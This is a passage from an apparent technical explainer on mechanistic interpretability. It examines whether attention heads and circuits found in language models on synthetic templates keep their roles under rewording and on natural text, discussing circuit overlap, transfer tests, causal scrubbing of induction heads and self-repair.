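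The added connections lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well as "John". This makes the circuit worse at the task but a better description of the model, which has the same conflict. The label "S-inhibition" is slightly too narrow, because these heads suppress repeated names, and the subject was the only repeated name in the original templates. Nainani and colleagues call them "inhibition heads".

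The model still has to favour one of two repeated names. It picks the right one partly because heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the intact model. The order of the names also matters a great deal. On the sentences with two mentions of "Mary", the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. Nainani and colleagues link this to head 2.2, a previous token head, but leave the details of the mechanism to future work. At the word after a name, this head attended to the name with a weight of about 0.57 if the name came first in the sentence, but only about 0.26 if it came later. If they are right, some of the model's success comes from a word-order preference unrelated to who receives the drink.

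This is good evidence that the heads stay important when the sentence changes, but weaker evidence that they behave in the same way. In the intact model, several heads attended differently on the new sentences, and the name movers were among the most changed. A name mover that copies "John" more often than before still copies names, and ablating it still has a large effect, but it identifies the indirect object less accurately. The rewording was also mild, since every example keeps the opening "When John and Mary went to the store" and only adds a short statement in the middle.

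### The word "and"

A change to the opening can matter much more. In the original study, the S-inhibition heads mostly transmitted the position where the repeated name first appeared. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that this signal depends on the word "and" in GPT-2 small. Only 43% of the logit difference remained when they replaced "and" with "alongside", compared with 93% after three other changes to the sentences.

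In "When John and Mary went to the store", John's position can be described as the second word, the first name, or the name before "and". Templates that always join the names with "and" can't be used to distinguish these descriptions. Such templates are the norm. All 14 indirect-object templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, for instance, contain "[A] and [B]" or "[B] and [A]". The S-inhibition heads may therefore transmit something closer to "avoid the name before 'and'" than to "avoid the first name".

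The model may handle "John alongside Mary" badly just because the phrase is unusual, which could explain some of the loss. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful when describing what a head does. The description "sends the position of the repeated name" and one that mentions "and" both fit every sentence in the original data, but they make different predictions for "Mary was at the store when John arrived".

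### What can lower the overlap between two circuits

Nainani and colleagues started from a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. A different approach is to search for a new circuit for each wording and see how much the circuits have in common. The search is usually automatic. Researchers estimate from gradients how much each connection between two components affects the answer, average these scores over many prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores. They then compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

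$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is stricter than the percentage of connections shared. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 70, the index is 70/130, or 54%.

A low index can mean that the model solves the task differently under the two wordings, but it can also come from noise and the choice of cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model uses the same mechanism for both wordings, and that 60 connections matter a lot while another 400 matter a little and about equally. A researcher keeps the top 100 connections for each wording. Both circuits contain the 60 strong connections, and each fills its other 40 places from the 400 weak ones. Because the weak scores are nearly tied, chance differences in the sample of prompts determine which ones get in, and on average only 4 of them will be in both circuits. The circuits then share 64 connections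 out of 136, an overlap of 47%. With a cut-off of 60, the overlap would have been 100%.

More prompts would reduce the noise in the averages but wouldn't remove the dependence on the cut-off. It therefore helps to measure, as a baseline, how much two circuits overlap when the wording is the same and only the sample differs. Overlap between wordings is evidence of a changed mechanism only to the extent that it falls below this baseline.

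### Paraphrased instructions

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured such a baseline for models that act as judges by rating a text from 1 to 5. For each task, they built pairs of prompts that deserve opposite ratings. They then scored every connection in the model by its estimated effect on the expected rating, which is the average of the five ratings weighted by the model's probabilities. To get the baseline, they split the pairs at random into two halves, found a circuit for each half, and compared the two circuits.

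They then changed the prompts in two steps. A light paraphrase turned "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" into "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." A heavier one also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B". With the top 200 connections, the overlap with the original circuit was as follows:

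| Model | Task | Light paraphrase | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammaticality | 73.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity of two sentences | 66.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 74.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammaticality | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity of two sentences | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 53.5% | 44.4% |

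Rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than drawing a new sample did. The overlap after rewording was 74.9%, compared with a baseline of 65–70% between samples for the same model and task. Randomly chosen connections would have overlapped by less than 5%.

Feldhus and colleagues treat the baseline as a practical ceiling, but the overlap between a paraphrased circuit and the original can exceed it, because the two halves contain different sentences, whereas a paraphrase changes only the instruction around them. How closely the effect of rewording matches that of resampling also varies. With the top 100 connections, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for sentence similarity overlapped by 59.6% after a light paraphrase and by 75.2% across halves, so the rewording had an effect of its own there. On Gemma-3-12B's grammaticality task, the overlap was higher after the paraphrase (56.2%) than across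 halves (34.9%).

In the same data, the overlap depends heavily on the cut-off. For sentence similarity on Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap after renaming the labels was 17.7% with the top 50 connections, 31.6% with the top 100 and 42.4% with the top 200. Reporting only the smallest circuits would suggest that new labels change nearly the whole circuit.

Noise can be large in big models too. In Gemma-3-27B, the connections found on two halves of the grammaticality data overlapped by only 33.6%, even though the wording was the same. The components at the ends of those connections (heads and MLPs) overlapped by 65.4%. Feldhus and colleagues suspect that the larger model has several equivalent routes through the same components, and that the two halves of the data happen to pick out different routes. Overlap between components is therefore a better guide than overlap between connections to whether a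 head keeps its role, although it counts MLPs as well as heads.

The search method also affects which circuit is found. Feldhus and colleagues compared their gradient-based circuits with those from ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, on the same ten pairs of prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by about 3%, far less than any figure in the table above. It therefore makes no sense to compare a circuit from one study with a circuit found on reworded prompts in another unless both used the same method.

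Changing the form of the answer had a clearer effect on individual heads. Feldhus and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to judge the same sentences with either a rating from 1 to 5 or a yes or no. Of the 17 heads they analysed in the two grammaticality circuits, only three (45.3, 46.12 and 47.7) belonged to both, while nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. Most of these heads seem to help turn the judgement into one kind of answer, although a person would say the judgement is the same either way. A study that used only ratings could easily have described all twelve heads in the rating circuit as judging grammar.

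### Templates that overlap very little

Rewording appears to have a much larger effect in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. One of its tasks is subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue a phrase with a singular or plural verb. A circuit in GPT-2 small was identified separately for each of 1,000 prompts from many templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

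Noise is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. Every circuit came from a single prompt, so all the comparisons were equally exposed to noise, but the circuits within each group agreed. The cut-off was also the same for every circuit, so something about the templates must have changed which connections mattered.

But the templates differ in more than their wording. Compare two phrases of the kinds that the study used:

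- "The doctor from the villages" (the verb agrees with "doctor")
- "The doctors that the pilot" (the verb agrees with "pilot")

The model has to ignore the nearest noun in the phrase about the villages but use it in the phrase about the pilot, so a head that reads the latest noun would hurt performance on the first and help on the second. The corrupted prompts change "doctor" to "doctors" in the first phrase and "pilot" to "pilots" in the second, so the experiment traces information from different places in the phrase. Linguists would call both tasks subject-verb agreement, but a model could reasonably handle them differently, and the two groups of templates may reflect this.

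Such differences can affect which verb form the model favours. In the study, the circuits for the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" overlapped by 12.6%. When the researchers ran the teachers prompt through the senators circuit, the model switched to favouring the wrong verb form. The probability of the right forms minus that of the wrong ones fell from 0.12 to −0.22. Running the senators prompt through the teachers circuit had a milder effect, lowering the difference from 0.35 to 0.26.

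*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. It also tests whether sparse models avoid this problem. These models are trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which gives smaller circuits, and they might have to use the same circuit for every template. They did not do so on two Python coding tasks. When the task was to close a quotation with the right mark, circuits for different templates overlapped by 31% in a sparse model and 37% in an ordinary model of similar quality. When the task was to continue an "else" or "elif" correctly, the overlap was 39% in both.

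### Running one wording's circuit on another

Overlap is an indirect measure because two circuits can share most of their connections and still differ in the few that determine the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* therefore tests more directly whether a circuit found on one version of a task reproduces the model's behaviour on another.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small and two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The versions of the task differed in syntax (active or passive), complexity (two people or three) or subject matter (names or single letters). Each version had 600 prompts for finding the circuit and 200 for testing it. The researchers counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit from another version performed worse than the version's own circuit by more than the noise, which they estimated by resampling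 the test prompts.

| | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 136 pairs of versions | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect-object task | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small, sequence completion | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the sequence completion task, the model continues a repeated sequence, which is the standard task for induction heads. The circuits for this task transferred in every case in all three models. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, no pair of circuits transferred both ways.

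A circuit may transfer in only one direction because the harder version of the task needs everything that the easier one needs and something more. This would fit the repeated names, where the circuit for two mentions of "Mary" contained the whole original circuit and ten more connections. If so, a head can keep its role across both versions even though the circuit from the easier one fails on the harder one.

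Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred only one way, and 45% for the seven pairs that did not transfer. Overlap did follow transfer closely in one series of prompts, which listed objects in boxes and asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct what one of the boxes contained. These prompts kept the same wording and varied only the position of the answer. The same circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell from 60–76% for neighbouring positions to 41% for the first and eighth.

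A weakness of the transfer test is that a borrowed circuit can fail by scoring too low but not by scoring too high. On sentences with two mentions of "Mary", the original indirect-object circuit scored 1.29, against about 0.77 for the circuit that Nainani and colleagues found on those sentences. The original circuit would have passed, even though its high score came from the ablation.

All 26 heads were reused, yet circuits failed to transfer in the same model on the same task. The size of the circuits probably explains part of this difference. Nainani and colleagues looked for heads with large effects and found circuits of 110 to 130 connections. The transfer test kept the top 5% of all connections, which is roughly 1,500 in GPT-2 small. A circuit of that size must contain many weak connections, and these may vary between versions of the task while the strongest heads stay the same. The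 transfer test also changed the task more, since adding a third person or replacing names with letters departs further from the original templates than stating that Mary was happy.

Mixing several wordings in one dataset doesn't settle whether a head matters for all of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes a deliberately extreme case, a dataset of half addition problems and half questions about objects in boxes. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the usual method returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. This circuit mostly combined connections from two different circuits. Only 28% of its connections belonged to both the circuit for addition alone and the circuit for the boxes alone, and nearly all the rest belonged to just one. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the boxes circuit scored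 0.12 on addition. A head's average score over 15 templates could hide the same thing on a smaller scale, if the head matters a great deal on five templates and not at all on the other ten. Only a separate score for each template would reveal this.

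## Whether a head does the same job where the pattern occurs in real text

Reworded templates are still written to test a model, so a stronger test uses text that people wrote for other reasons. Researchers can find the same pattern in that text, ablate the head at those positions, and measure whether the model's predictions get worse. The result is the head's conditional importance for the pattern.

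Induction heads are the best place to start because a short program can find their pattern, "A B … A", which is just a repeated token and the token that followed its first occurrence. Finding every sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other would take a parser or a lot of reading.

### The test step by step

1. Find candidate heads on synthetic input, such as random tokens with a repetition in them.
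2. Search a corpus for positions where the same pattern occurs.
3. Ablate the candidate heads and record how much the predictions at those positions get worse.
4. Ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and measure at the same positions.
5. Ablate the candidate heads again and measure at positions without the pattern.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating the candidate heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats where the pattern occurs. If ablating random heads from the same layers raises it by 0.25, the candidates are barely more important than other heads, and the model may be sensitive to any damage in those layers. If ablating random heads raises it by only 0.02, but ablating the candidates also raises the loss by 0.30 nats at positions without the pattern, the candidates are important for a reason that isn't specific to the pattern.

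As with indirect-object sentences, researchers must decide in step 2 whether to include cases where the expected word doesn't follow. In an article about the Danube, "Commission" might follow "Danube" the first time and "basin" the second, so an induction head would make the second prediction worse. Counting only repetitions with the same continuation excludes these cases. A looser rule counts any position whose next token has appeared earlier in the text. In a long article, this rule includes most occurrences of "the", whether or not induction is involved.

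Even a strict rule catches some positions where copying would give the wrong prediction. Kissane and colleagues studied a sparse autoencoder feature in a small two-layer model that activates when "board" should come next by induction, for example at the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. In a million tokens, they found 68 positions where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was not the right prediction, often because induction pointed more strongly to another token.

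### Induction heads from random tokens to web text

Researchers usually find induction heads by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed that same token in the first copy. The head's score is its average attention weight on those positions. Random tokens have no grammar or familiar phrases, so the repetition is the only pattern the head can use.

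On meaningful text, induction heads can do fuzzy pattern completion, in which the earlier passage resembles the current one without matching it token for token. Tests on random tokens can't detect this ability, because the only resemblances there are exact repeats.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, identified heads on synthetic input and then examined them on web text. One of the models was OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The synthetic input was 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a single random pair "A B" somewhere in the filler and a second "A" later on. A head became a candidate if it gave the token after the first "A" at least 50 times the attention it would get from an even spread, or about a fifth of the head's total attention. Four of the model's 256 heads passed: 5.10, 7.0, 9.8 and 12.14.

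On these sequences the intact model predicted "B" only 4.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to zero without the four heads, and to 1.3% without four random heads from the same layers. Removing the four heads lowered accuracy only 1.4 times as much as removing the random ones. Xu attributes the small ratio to other heads in those layers with roles close to induction. The low starting accuracy also limits the ratio, because removing the four heads can't lower accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, however important they are.

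Xu then ablated the same four heads in OLMoE on OpenWebText. At positions where induction might help, this affected the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as ablating matched random heads did, and the logit of the correct token 13.5 times as much. The four heads stood out from random heads more on web text than on the input used to identify them. Xu also ablated induction heads found on synthetic input in Pythia-410M, a smaller model, and this raised the loss at such positions.

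The exact ratios don't support strong conclusions, partly because Xu gives no absolute values for the web text. A ratio of 7.5 could mean a drop of 15 points against 2, or of 0.75 against 0.1. The positions also come from the loose rule, which requires only that the next token appeared earlier in the context. Many of them probably have nothing to do with induction, which would dilute the effect of the candidate heads, but the rule also guarantees that copying the right earlier token would have helped.

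The choice of random heads also adds uncertainty, because Xu normally used a single random draw for each comparison. In a separate check on a larger set of heads in OLMoE, Xu repeated the random ablation with eight more draws. Accuracy on the synthetic sequences ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%, compared with 4.8% for the intact model. With that much variation, another draw could have given a noticeably different ratio on web text as well.

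Xu concludes that the circuit found on synthetic input is the one that does induction on real text. The experiment supports the weaker claim that these four heads contribute to induction on real text. Other heads may contribute too, including some that a test on random tokens would miss because they work only on meaningful passages.

The drop in performance also doesn't show which part of the job a head does. When Xu ablated eight previous token heads in OLMoE, which the induction heads depend on, accuracy on the synthetic sequences fell to 0.3%, almost as low as with the induction heads ablated. Both kinds of head would look important in an ablation at matching positions. Telling them apart requires looking at where they attend, or a more detailed intervention.

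### What induction heads use on OpenWebText

Causal scrubbing is a more detailed intervention of this kind, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* to test explanations of a model's behaviour. Researchers state which information a component is supposed to use, then replace everything else it receives with values from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the replacements should not worsen the model's performance.

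In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers and eight heads per layer. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads from their attention patterns. The researchers tested them on OpenWebText, but only at positions where the current token was on a fixed list. To compile the list, they compared two simple ways of predicting the next token. One used only the current token, and the other also gave a bonus to whatever had followed that token earlier in the same text. A token went on the list if the bonus improved predictions after it on average.

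Unlike Xu, the researchers didn't check whether the next token had appeared before, so the data include positions where induction gives the wrong answer. A fall in performance on such data is better evidence that the heads are useful overall, although the list is still biased toward tokens after which induction tends to work.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of both heads with outputs from another text, the loss at these positions rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They did not report the rise for two random heads from the same layer, so it's hard to say how unusual a rise of 0.053 is. But it can be used as a scale for testing explanations, where an explanation scores 100% if it restores the loss to 0.160 and 0% if it leaves the loss at 0.213.

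The standard account of induction makes three claims about what the heads need. Their queries depend only on the current token, their keys only on the output of a previous token head, and their values only on the token that they copy. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and went on to loosen the account step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
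|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other layer-0 heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the actual attention patterns of four layer-0 heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| The last three tokens, with three layer-0 heads treated as if they read only the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
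| The same, with common exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovers only about a third of the heads' effect, even at positions chosen to suit induction. This did not surprise the Redwood team, and some of the people who first described induction heads predicted it roughly correctly when the team asked them.

The claim about values holds up well, so these heads largely copy the token they attend to. Most of the error concerns where they attend. Allowing the queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens reduced the error considerably, which fits the idea that the heads respond more strongly when several tokens match. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at a later "urs" the preceding "D" is additional evidence that "ley" comes next.

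The previous token head also behaved irregularly on real text. In "I've", it attended from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe. It behaved unusually after "a" or "an" and at full stops too. The last row of the table adds a crude rule for such cases. Someone who tested only on random tokens would have little reason to look for these irregularities.

The 89% is more informative than the 91% because the explanation that reaches it is more specific and could more easily have failed. The explanation that reaches 91% leaves four layer-0 heads running normally, so it specifies little about what they do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* later refined the explanation of induction heads by testing which paths through a model are responsible for the behaviour.

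These results support the name "induction head" but change its meaning somewhat. On web text, the heads find an earlier place that resembles the current one and copy what came next. The resemblance depends on more than a single repeated token.

### Two induction heads with different requirements

Heads that look alike on random input can also differ in how many matching tokens they need. When a random sequence repeats, all but the first few tokens in the second copy follow a long stretch that matches the first copy, so a head that needs only one matching token and a head that needs several will both do well on this test.

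In GPT-2 small, induction head 5.1 depends on a longer match with earlier text than head 5.5 does. Kissane and colleagues first noticed this difference in their sparse autoencoder features. They then took real examples in which head 5.1 performed induction after a longer match, and replaced one earlier token to shorten the match. Head 5.1's average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43.

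Suppose a contract contains "signed by Elena Petrova" and later "witnessed by Elena". The words "by Elena" match, which could lead both heads 5.1 and 5.5 to attend to "Petrova". Replacing the second "by" with "for" leaves only "Elena" as a match. Head 5.5 would probably still attend to "Petrova", whereas 5.1 would mostly stop. A person would expect "Petrova" next in both cases.

This also affects how to interpret a list of induction heads. Xu's synthetic sequences contain one repeated pair surrounded by random filler, so only one token matches. A head like 5.1 would probably fail that test but pass the one with whole repeated sequences. The indirect-object templates also provide only a one-token match, since the first "John" follows "and" in the usual example and the second follows a comma. This may be why Wang and colleagues' circuit includes 5.5 as an induction head but not 5.1, although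 its induction heads do something other than copy the next token.

A high score on repeated random tokens is good evidence that a head can do induction, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often the head will do so in ordinary prose. Repeated names and quotations provide long matches, but many other repetitions are only one token long, and head 5.1 will contribute little in those cases.

### Subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences

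Grammatical patterns are harder to find automatically, but they allow a direct comparison between templates and natural sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. It starts with templates such as "The guard near the doctors", where the verb must be singular even though the nearest noun is plural. The paper's circuit contains 18 MLP neurons and one attention head, 13.7, which carries information about the subject's number to the position before the verb.

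They then collected 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. For each opening, they wrote a counterpart by hand that differed only in number. For instance, "The origins of Imagism are" became "The origin of Imagism is". They also changed past-tense verbs to the present tense where necessary.

The metric is the log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. *Necessity* is the share of this difference that disappears when the researchers mean-ablate the circuit. *Sufficiency* is how much the difference changes when they give the circuit its activations from the counterpart sentence, as a percentage of the change from replacing the whole sentence.

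| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Openings from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The WikiText figures lie within the range of the templates, and the gap between WikiText and the original template is smaller than the gaps between some of the templates. This shows a clear transfer to natural sentences. The WikiText sentences also cover much more varied subjects, including antimony, hurricanes and cricket rules, whereas the templates are about guards and doctors.

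The sample still differs greatly from ordinary Wikipedia text. All 80 openings begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, as the templates do, and stop immediately before the verb. The listed examples also begin at the start of a sentence, so the model was apparently given none of the article's earlier text. In the article, earlier sentences might have made a singular or plural verb likely.

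Another test on templates shows why such restrictions could matter. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence with plural "guards" reduced the model's preference for a singular verb from 3.70 to 0.56 but did not reverse it. None of the 80 WikiText openings has such an adverb, so testing on them could not have revealed this problem. Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% when the added text was an adjective, a longer phrase before the verb or an introductory phrase such as "At the office".

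Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that read the number at the end of the phrase may work only after a noun. If so, head 13.7 might carry the number as usual while later components fail to use it. The WikiText test can't show whether this happens, because it replaced the activations of the head and the neurons together. On the original template, the head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, but there are no figures for the head alone on WikiText.

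### Discourse relations in different corpora

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, applied circuits found in one collection of real text to others. They studied how GPT-2 medium uses words such as "so" and "but" to choose a continuation. For example, the model should continue "Bob is hungry, so" with "he goes to the canteen", and "Bob is hungry, but" with "the canteen is closed". Their circuits consist of connections between heads and MLPs, so they offer less direct evidence about any single head.

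Researchers found a circuit for each of 13 discourse relations, including cause, contrast and example, in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of news articles in which linguists have labelled how neighbouring statements relate. Circuits with about 200 connections recovered roughly 90% of the model's logit difference, while random circuits of that size recovered almost nothing.

The researchers then tried the same circuits on three other labelled datasets and compared them with circuits found on each dataset. With about 200 connections, the news circuits came close to each dataset's own. The news circuits transferred worst to chat messages between players of a board game, where they had recovered only 50% after the first 100 connections. One message that caused trouble was "yay!!!!!", followed by "because" and "I don't care who wins now", a kind of writing that rarely appears in news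 articles.

This is a wider range of writing than the WikiText sentences cover, but the prompts were only partly natural. In each prompt, the model had to complete the discourse with one of two listed options. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative continuations. Miao and Kan also fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on examples from the news corpus so that it would follow the instruction, and it reached about 80% accuracy.

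Some of the shared circuit may therefore handle the instruction rather than the discourse relation. The indirect-object circuit offers some support for this, because it recovered about half of the logit difference on the news data even though it was built for choosing between names. It shared only about 20 connections with the discourse circuits, but any circuit that helps the model choose one of two items in its context could recover part of the difference. The further improvement to 90% is better evidence for something specific to discourse.

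The fine-tuning may also have strengthened the connections that the experiment later found, so the results describe a model adapted to this kind of question. They don't show that the same heads process "because" when the original GPT-2 medium runs on a news article without any instruction.

### Retrieving a planted sentence

Retrieval heads find relevant information earlier in a text and pass it on to the current position. Researchers commonly look for these heads by planting a sentence in unrelated text and asking the model about it at the end. Planting the sentence lets researchers control the answer and its position, but makes the task rather artificial. If the planted sentence is "The secret code is" followed by a code, and the question is "What is the secret code?", a head can find the right place by matching "secret code". A realistic question about a long report might share no words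 with the relevant passage.

Xu used this secret-code task with a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with examples of the task mixed in. When the model had to repeat the planted code, four heads in the first layer (0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15) attended to it with weights between 0.14 and 0.27. No other head in the layer exceeded 0.07. Ablating the four heads together reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while accuracy was 85% after ablating four other heads in the layer.

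Xu also measured the loss on text without the planted task. It rose from 1.706 to 1.823 without the retrieval heads, to 1.802 without the four control heads and to 1.754 without another random set from the same layer. So the retrieval heads were essential for the planted code but mattered about as much as ordinary heads for the rest of the text. Xu takes a similar result from earlier in training as a sign that these heads mostly do retrieval and little general language modelling.

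Stories also require retrieval. If a story introduces a rabbit called Pip and later reads "the rabbit's name was", the model has to recover "Pip" from the earlier sentence. Such positions are probably a small share of all tokens, so the average loss could hide a large effect there. Testing whether the secret-code heads also retrieve names would require collecting those positions and repeating the ablation at them. The reverse comparison would also be useful, because heads chosen for their effect on realistic questions might include some that never respond to a planted code.

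### Positions without the pattern

Even if a head clearly does the same job wherever the pattern occurs, it may do other things elsewhere. For example, the explanations in the Redwood analysis of induction heads apply only after tokens on the chosen list, and they recovered a smaller share of the loss when the researchers evaluated them on all tokens. The researchers also wrote that heads 1.5 and 1.6 probably do some things besides induction, and that they kept the label for simplicity and consistency with earlier work.

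The smaller share doesn't show what else the heads do. They might do a different job at the remaining positions, or they might do induction there in a way the explanation describes badly, for example by matching related words. There was a hint of this in head 0.2, in layer 0, which usually attended to earlier copies of the current token but at "GOP" also attended to "Democratic" and "Party". A search for repeated tokens would not include that position.

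Positions that don't match the pattern contain every other pattern the head might respond to, so they are not a neutral baseline for the matching positions. An average effect near zero across them is therefore as ambiguous as a corpus-wide score near zero.

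## Measuring a head's importance over a whole corpus

A search for one pattern covers only a small part of what a head does on natural text. To avoid choosing a pattern in advance, researchers can score a head at every token of a large sample and average the scores. They can compute each score by ablation or by tracing, which estimates how much the head contributed while the model ran normally.

### Direct and total effects

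In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, the Pile, and measured each head's effect in two ways.

A head's *direct effect* is the amount it adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. The model's final vector is the sum of every component's output, so if the last normalisation step is treated as fixed, that logit is also a sum with one term per component. The head's direct effect is its term in this sum.

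The *total effect* is the change in the correct logit when the researchers ablate the head and let everything after it recompute. They used resample ablation, and took the replacement output from an unrelated passage of the Pile. Such a passage rarely supports the right token, so the ablation removes nearly all of the direct effect. If no later component depended on the head, the logit would fall by that amount. It often falls by less, and the difference is the self-repair:

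$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table sets this head beside three invented ones:

| | Direct effect | Self-repair | Change in logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Partial repair | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
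| Full repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Idle head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a head adds half a logit to the right answer every time the model runs, but the rest of the model fully compensates when the head is ablated, its ablation score is zero. An idle head, which adds nothing, also scores zero. A low score on a corpus therefore doesn't prove that a head is idle.

The direct effect is also an incomplete measure of importance, because a head may affect the output only through later heads. For example, the duplicate token heads in the indirect-object circuit pass information to later heads about which name is repeated. Such a head could have a direct effect near zero but a large total effect.

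### Self-repair on the Pile

Rushing and Nanda averaged both measures over the million tokens and found that many heads in Pythia-1B had a smaller total effect than direct effect. They found the same in models of other sizes and families, including GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B.

A head's direct effect is large on only a few tokens, so an average over the whole corpus is mostly an average over tokens where that effect is small. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, self-repair was common for heads in later layers, but it was incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

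They see this as partly good news for circuit research. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that they would still stand out even if ablation missed a large fraction of their effect. The main risk is that researchers could wrongly include or leave out borderline heads.

The 2% rule selects tokens where the head directly supports the right answer and gives little information about tokens where the head works through later heads. Rushing and Nanda also tracked only the correct token's logit, so they would hardly detect a head that helps by lowering the logits of wrong answers, although its effect would show up in the loss.

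Repair was too irregular for its average rate to be used to correct ablation scores. In Pythia-410M, later components compensated for heads 20.6 and 22.11 on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For head 20.14, the direct effect at a token had no clear relationship to the result of ablating the head there. At some tokens the compensation was larger than the original effect, so ablation raised the correct logit.

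### Where the compensation comes from

Some self-repair involves no other head or MLP at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the vector, so the new divisor *S′* is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. For a head whose output reaches only the final vector, the change in the correct logit is

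$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Then the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. The effect of normalisation also depends on the type of ablation. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head that supports the right answer can even raise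 that answer's logit.

A second source is neurons in later MLPs that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of the compensation at any one token, but which neurons these are varies between prompts. When the researchers listed the ten neurons that compensated most for head 10.11 in Pythia-160M at each token, no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens.

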